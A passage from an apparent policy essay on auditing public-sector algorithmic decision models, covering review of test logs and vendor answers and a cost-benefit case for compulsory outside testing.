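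Dates can show whether a criterion was set before testing. If the earliest test result is from 9 May and the document setting the minimum recall was last changed on 14 May, the reviewer needs the earlier version to see whether the change corrected a spelling mistake or lowered the minimum, say from 55% to 45%. The reviewer should also check the test log for missing runs. If the runs are numbered 1 to 31 and the log contains only 24, the reviewer should ask for the other seven.

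If a vendor refuses to answer a question, the reviewer should record the refusal and the resulting risk. The person who signs learns far more from "The vendor would not say whether our past applications were in its training data, so recall may be overstated" than from "vendor documentation incomplete".

### Whether outside tests should be compulsory

All three regimes leave most of the checking to the institution or its supplier. The case for binding tests by outsiders rests partly on the record of American agencies, which could decide for themselves whether the duty applied and whether they had met it. Outsiders have also found problems that suppliers missed, as Michigan's researchers did with the first Epic sepsis model. Small agencies may also lack the staff to test well. Langevin reports that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a criminal justice agency with few resources,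 was still developing its AI governance procedures.

The usual objections are cost and delay, and both can be serious. On its earlier figures, the benefits office expects its model to save £540,000 a year compared with the present procedure. Suppose an outside test costs £100,000 and postpones release by three months, which loses £135,000 of savings. Without the test, the office might release a faulty model that does no better than random selection, which would cost £540,000 more than the present procedure over a year before anyone noticed. If the test would certainly catch the fault, it pays for itself when the chance of a fault is above these levels:

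| | Release delayed by three months | Test takes place during the shadow run |
|---|---:|---:|
| One office pays for the test | 35% | 19% |
| Twenty offices share the cost | 21% | 1% |

A compulsory outside test of a model that only one office uses would often cost more than it saved. If twenty offices share the model and the test causes no extra delay, even a small chance of a serious fault justifies it. All four figures would be lower if a missed fault could do more damage, for example by creating unlawful debts, and higher if the test overlooked some faults.

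Box-ticking is a stronger objection to compulsory testing than cost. A fixed list of questions encourages suppliers to prepare for those questions, and a certificate may make buyers less careful about checking the system in their own conditions. Commercial pressure can also influence the testers, as it did at the credit rating agencies. A regulator could reduce these problems by choosing the testers itself, charging suppliers a fee, changing the test cases each time and publishing the results with the conditions they cover. Buyers would still have to test the model on their own applicants, because an outside test can't show how it will perform in every office.

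Binding outside tests are most worthwhile for models that many institutions share and for decisions that can take away someone's income, home or liberty. For other systems, an uninvolved internal reviewer can be enough if that person can delay a release and the institution publishes its reasons whenever it overrules them.
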